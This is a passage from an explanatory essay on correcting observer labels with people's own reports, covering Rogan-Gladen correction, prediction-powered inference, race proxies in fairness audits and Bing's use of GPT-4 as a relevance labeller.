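If 90% of people reply usefully and their wants are split 60 to 40, asking is worthwhile as long as the annoyance is below 0.36. If 95% of people want the same thing, the limit falls to 0.045, and the model should usually answer without asking.

Ordinary preference data can discourage clarifying questions even when they would lead to better answers. A rater who compares a full answer with a clarifying question sees only the conversation so far, and the full answer looks more helpful, particularly if it matches the rater's reading of the request. In 2024, Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi proposed judging each reply by how the conversation would continue, so that a clarifying question is rated well if it leads to an answer that suits the particular user. Models trained this way did modestly better on ambiguous factual questions than models trained on ordinary preferences,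 but the researchers simulated the rest of each conversation instead of collecting it from real users.

Echo Group's system requested labels for the cases where its predictions were least certain. This is efficient for learning as much as possible from each interruption, but it would be a poor way to measure how often the system is right, because the uncertain cases aren't typical.

### Privacy, burden and the people who don't answer

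Labels from people's own reports can be cheap once a company has users. Ma and colleagues put the cost at $0.08 per answer and the time at ten seconds, compared with $0.17 and 18 seconds for a crowdworker. Using three crowdworkers per question, which is common, would cost about $0.51. These figures leave out the cost of running a chatbot that thousands of people want to use. A researcher without one has to recruit participants, as FHIBE's makers did.

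Paying people to answer surveys gets responses, but some come from people who should be excluded. Users completed 84% of Echo Group's surveys, a very high rate, but some also sent the chatbot junk messages to trigger more paid questions. The researchers excluded several thousand accounts for this and other reasons, such as users disguising their location.

When people aren't paid for feedback, the problem is usually that few respond. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 300 are not, and that 2% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating. The company receives 14 positive and 30 negative ratings, an approval rate of 32% when the true figure is 70%. With 100 times as many users, the rate would still be 32%. Comparing two versions of a chatbot is safer because the same habits affect both, unless one version changes who responds. Users have also rewarded flattery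 in their ratings, which more responses wouldn't fix.

Protecting people's privacy makes it harder to collect accurate reports and to share them. Echo Group had software read every message so that it could ask people about their messages at the right moment. Its users had agreed to this when they signed up, but people seldom read such terms closely. The researchers protected users by leaving out conversations about health, religion and money, and by not releasing the rest. The comparison between users and outsiders therefore doesn't cover some of the subjects on which people's feelings are hardest to guess, and other researchers can't re-examine the conversations. FHIBE's makers could publish their images because they had asked for permission, which is part of why the collection is so small.

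Some people can't be asked. The dead can't correct their death certificates, infants can't rate their pain, and nobody could trace most of the people in millions of old web photographs. People also forget how they felt. A company could find the speaker in a ten-year-old recording and ask how they identify, but the speaker may no longer remember whether they were angry.

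## What can a small sample of own reports correct?

A few hundred own reports can correct the totals and averages that a developer calculates from a large set of observer labels, but not most of the individual labels. They can also show which of several raters comes closest to the subjects' own answers. Both uses need a validation sample, a small set of cases with both observer labels and own-report labels. A company with observer labels for 100,000 users might ask 500 of them for their own reports.

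### Correcting a total

Epidemiologists often have to estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It requires the test's sensitivity (also called recall), which is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, which is the share of people without the disease who test negative. The same correction works for raters who judge whether people belong to a group.

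Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 people belong to a group, and that raters detect 70% of the members and clear 95% of everyone else. The raters correctly label 700 members and wrongly add 450 other people, so they label 1,150 people, or 11.5%, as members. The correction works backwards from that figure:

true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.115 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.065 / 0.65, which gives the true 10%.

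The total is now right, but 39% of the people labelled as members still don't belong to the group, and the labels still miss 300 people who do. The formula can't show which labels are wrong. A developer could replace each "member" label with a probability of 61% and each "not a member" label with 3.4%, which would show the uncertainty. But any yes-or-no decision about each person would stay the same, because 61% is above half and 3.4% is below it.

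The correction can also make an estimate much less precise. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance arises because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

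With even fewer cases, the formula can give impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one dataset, the estimate of the judge's specificity rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of a related problem with weak judges. If sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies small errors.

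### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method works for averages and many other statistics as well as for totals. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of cheap labels with a small set of trusted ones. To estimate an average, the method has three steps:

1. Average the cheap labels over all the cases that have only those.
2. In the validation sample, find the average difference between the cheap label and the trusted one.
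3. Subtract that difference from the first average.

Written as a formula, with f for a cheap label, Y for a trusted one, N cases in the large set and n in the validation sample, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − Y)

In the example above, the cheap labels put the share of members at 11.5%. In a typical validation sample, raters would label 11.5% of people as members, while 10% would say they were members. Subtracting this 1.5-point difference from the first estimate gives 10%. The method can also correct an average rating. In WRIME, readers' average rating for anger was 0.18 below the writers', so if readers rated 100,000 similar posts, a researcher could add 0.18 to their average.

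The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N). When N is large, nearly all of it comes from the first term. If raters were always wrong by the same amount, that term would be zero, because a constant error has no variance. The method therefore works best when errors are consistent, even if they are large.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on seven problems. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 trusted labels with the method and 449 without it. They counted the labels needed for six of the problems. The method reduced that number by the smallest proportion for a question about gene expression, from 900 to 764. In all seven problems, treating the predictions as true gave a confidence interval that missed the right answer.

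If the raters' labels are inaccurate enough, subtracting their errors adds more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adjusting the weight given to those labels, to zero if necessary. The table compares the methods for the invented group above, assuming that raters have labelled 100,000 people and that 500 of those people, chosen at random, have reported their own membership.

| Method | 95% margin of error around the true 10% |
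|---|---|
| The 500 own reports alone | ±2.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±2.1 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than using the 500 reports alone, because it uses them only to estimate the raters' error rates and ignores that about 10% of the sample said they were members. With the best weight, prediction-powered inference makes the 500 reports as informative as about 800 would be alone. The gain is useful but modest, even with 100,000 observer labels, because these raters make so many mistakes.

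The older Rogan–Gladen formula is more useful when the validation sample has the wrong mix of people. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the share of positive cases in the validation sample from 30% to 70%, while the share in the test data was about 51%. The Rogan–Gladen estimates stayed within 0.007 of the truth on average. A method that recalibrated the judge's scores was off by as much as 0.14 in either direction. Researchers can therefore recruit extra members of a small group to measure how often raters miss them, and still estimate the group's true size.

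### Whose answers count as the trusted ones?

Since 2025, researchers have mostly applied these corrections to labels made by language models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out both methods for AI judges, and *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library for evaluating generative AI this way. Part of the appeal is that poor predictions fail to improve precision but don't make the result invalid, as long as the model made them independently of the data under study (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026).

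Poor labels can be of almost no use even in large numbers. *The RAT* (2026) added up to 5,000 labels from an AI judge to 200 human labels. The judge had a high rate of false positives, and the researchers concluded that its labels couldn't replace even a modest amount of human annotation.

Much of this work takes its trusted labels from human annotators, which is reasonable for checking whether an answer is factually correct. But if the target is whether the person who asked was satisfied, correcting an AI judge with annotators' labels only brings its average closer to the annotators' average. The statistics are the same whoever supplies the labels, so a paper can report a valid confidence interval for what observers think, and readers can easily mistake it for one about the subjects themselves.

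Surveys are an exception. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) covers market research in which a language model predicts people's answers and a smaller sample of real answers corrects the average prediction. The model can then be quite wrong about individuals, and even biased overall, without biasing the corrected average.

Researchers can also choose whom to ask. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) starts with a random sample, uses it to predict which demographic groups the model gets most wrong, and then collects more human answers from those groups. It weights each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an answer from someone with a 10% chance counts five times as much as one from someone with a 50% chance. Echo Group's chatbot could have used such weights to estimate averages from its surveys, which mostly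 asked about uncertain cases. But *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes that, for one method of this kind, the researcher must know every case's chance of selection, and none can be zero.

A developer with 500 own reports may also want to train on them. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) divides the sample, using some answers to improve the model and the rest to measure its remaining errors. Using the same answers for both would understate those errors, because the model was trained on them. It can also help to keep a model's full set of probabilities as labels, instead of only its top answer. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that this can materially affect how precise the corrected results are.

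### Audits when nobody recorded race

Errors in group labels are harder to correct when an auditor wants to compare groups. US lenders generally can't collect applicants' race for loans other than mortgages, so regulators checking for discrimination usually estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each racial group, BISG takes the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to the group, multiplies it by the share of the whole group that lives in the applicant's area, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The US consumer finance regulator used BISG in a case against Ally Bank that led to a $98 million settlement.

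In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) show how such guesses can go wrong. In their simplest example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everybody to their neighbourhood's majority group would find a gap of 100 points.

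The auditor could instead count each person in the rich neighbourhood as 70% A and 30% B. In this example that gives exactly 40 points, because neighbours all get the same decision. But suppose the lender also favours group A within each neighbourhood, approving 90% of A and 70% of B in the rich one, and 40% of A and 20% of B in the poor one.

| Lender's behaviour | True gap | Everyone assigned to the majority group | Everyone counted by probability |
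|---|---|---|---|
| Only the neighbourhood matters | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| The lender also favours A within neighbourhoods | 40 points | 58 points | 23 points |

Counting by probability fails in the second row because it treats neighbours as interchangeable, which hides discrimination between them. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million US mortgage applications that included applicants' own reports of race. When they inferred race from location alone, assigning each person to a single group overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and counting by probability understated them.

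Without own reports, the data often allow only a range of answers. In the second row, the lender approved 84 of the 100 people in the rich neighbourhood. Between 54 and 70 of them must have come from group A, because 70 of the people there belong to A and 30 to B. Anywhere from none to all of the 26 people approved in the poor neighbourhood could also have come from A. Group A's approval rate is therefore between 54% and 96%. Group B's falls from 56% to 14% as group A's rises, so the gap could be anything from 2 points in B's favour to 82 points in A's.

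Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, work out the narrowest possible ranges for several measures of unfairness. In their mortgage data, the ranges always included both the true gap and zero, so an auditor couldn't have told which group fared better. They learned more about an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Genetic data strongly predict both ancestry and the right dose, and using them, the researchers could show that the algorithm identified a need for a high dose less often in Asian patients than in others. They could not settle the comparison between Black and White patients.

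A wide range of estimates can still answer the main question. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the US tax agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although the agency doesn't record race. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* explains that the team checked its inferences about race against North Carolina voter records, which include people's own answers about their race.

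In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used the same state's records to test inferred race on 1.85 million voters. The method, which infers race from names and addresses, failed to identify 35% of the voters who had registered as Black. The researchers matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postal area, then compared each group's premiums with those of White voters.

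| Group | Extra monthly premium, own report of race | Extra monthly premium, inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.77 |

The same method overstated one gap and understated two, so an auditor could not correct all three by a single factor. If premiums had depended only on race, the mistakes would have shrunk the Black gap to $1.71. The gap grew instead because both the mistakes and the premiums varied with the racial make-up of an area. The direction of the error also depends on what an auditor measures. Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2025) found that inferred race understated the differences between White and non-White taxpayers in a US tax credit.

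A small sample of own reports helps more here than refining the guesses. In the two-neighbourhood example, a random sample of 400 applicants who stated their group would be enough to estimate the 40-point gap to within about nine points. Chen and colleagues note that US lenders may invite applicants to state their race, for compliance checks only, but applicants who accept may differ from those who decline.

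### How Bing chose its labeller

Own reports can also help a company decide who should label everything else, which can improve individual labels as well as totals. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft's search engine, Bing, did this. Bing had relied heavily on crowdworkers to judge whether search results were relevant. By late 2022 it was using language models, alongside expert human labellers, for most of the measurements it makes outside live traffic.

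Microsoft first collected feedback from employees and contractors doing their normal work, and from members of the public, on searches they had made for things they wanted. They marked results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time of the search, while looking at the full results page. Staff could review the marks before adding them to the collection. Microsoft used each pair of results with different marks to test whether a labeller would score the searcher's preferred result higher. The collection held roughly 2.5 million of these pairs, covering about fifty countries and ten languages.

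The company then tried different prompts for GPT-4 and kept the one whose labels best matched the searchers' preferences. The table compares it with human labellers.

| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowdworkers | Cost relative to typical crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Best crowdworkers, with training and close supervision | +19% | 5 times |
| Microsoft employees, mainly scientists and engineers | +24% | 8 times |
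| GPT-4 with the chosen prompt | +28% | One-twentieth |

When Microsoft retrained parts of its ranking system on the model's labels, the results improved as much in one step as they normally did in about six months. Microsoft measured this itself, but the result bears on whether better-chosen labels make a better product.

The comparison with employees slightly favoured the model, because Microsoft had selected the prompt for its agreement with searchers. The percentages are also relative, so a labeller that is 28% more accurate than typical crowdworkers may still often be wrong. The collection included descriptions of what searchers had wanted, and Thomas and colleagues expect the model's labels to be less accurate for ordinary queries, which have no such descriptions.

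They also found that the prompt's wording strongly affected how well the model agreed with human assessors. On a public TREC collection, where the assessors who labelled the documents had also written the search topics, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 versions of the prompt. Asking the model to score a page's topic and trustworthiness before its overall score raised kappa by 0.21 on average. Telling the model that it was a search quality rater lowered kappa by 0.04.

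Thomas and colleagues then reworded the best prompt in 42 ways without changing the task. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and nobody could have predicted the best prompt by reading them. But testing could identify a better prompt than the original. In 989 of 1,000 trials, the rewording that scored highest on a random half of the data also beat the original prompt on the other half.

A company may need only several hundred comparisons to choose between labellers. Suppose that one labeller matches askers 70% of the time and another 65%, and that exactly one of them is right in a quarter of cases. About 780 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A chatbot company could compare its contractors and AI judges this way, including judges that see a user's past ratings. But the test can only identify the best available labeller, which may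 still be poor.

### When the corrections fail

The validation sample has to represent everyone whose labels it corrects. Suppose that members of the invented group who are easy to recognise are also more likely to answer a survey, so that raters detect 90% of the members in the sample but only 70% of members overall. The Rogan–Gladen formula would then put the group at 7.6% of people instead of 10%. Weighting can fix a sample that researchers skewed on purpose, because they know each person's chance of selection, but they don't know each person's chance of answering.

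The raters' errors also have to stay the same between the validation sample and the data it corrects. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) compared ways of inferring race from voter records in four US states. The methods' performance differed between states, and it recommends that researchers collect people's own reports in each new setting. Errors can also differ between groups within one setting. A company comparing how angry women and men are at its chatbot needs to measure raters' errors separately for each group, because a single correction would leave any difference in those errors in the result.

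Errors can also change over time, for instance when a company updates its AI judge. At Bing, trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's recent work every week, and the system regularly relabels a fixed set of queries to catch sudden changes. But the assessors are observers, so they could miss a gradual change in what searchers want. Detecting such a change takes new feedback from searchers.

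Finally, people's own reports have to measure the target. If a company corrects a million labels using users' thumbs-up ratings, it will get a good estimate of how many replies users would give a thumbs-up, including those they would reward for flattery.

### Naming labels for what they record

Dataset makers can make some improvements without collecting new answers. They can call a column "perceived gender" instead of "gender", as FACET does, or "viewers' rating of anger" instead of "anger". They can record who the raters were, what they saw, what question they answered and whether "unsure" was an option. They can also state whether anyone asked the subjects themselves, and publish each rater's answer instead of only the majority vote. For preference data, the most useful extra detail is whether the judge had written the prompt and needed the answer.

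The same applies to reports based on the labels. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) treats demographic labels as part of an audit's measurement, because how auditors obtain or lose the labels changes the gaps they find and the remedy they recommend. Auditors who use inferred race should therefore name the method, give its error rates for each group if anyone has measured them, and report a range when the data don't support a single figure.

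Developers can word their claims about a model to match what its labels record. If a system was trained on raters' labels of scowling faces, its developer can say that it predicts whether viewers would call a face angry. Saying that it detects anger would require evidence from the people in the clips. Similarly, "users prefer longer answers" becomes "our contractors preferred longer answers to other people's questions". The more exact wording gives a buyer who wants to know how employees or students feel a reason to ask for evidence from the people in the clips before using the system, though it doesn't improve the model and a customer may ignore it.
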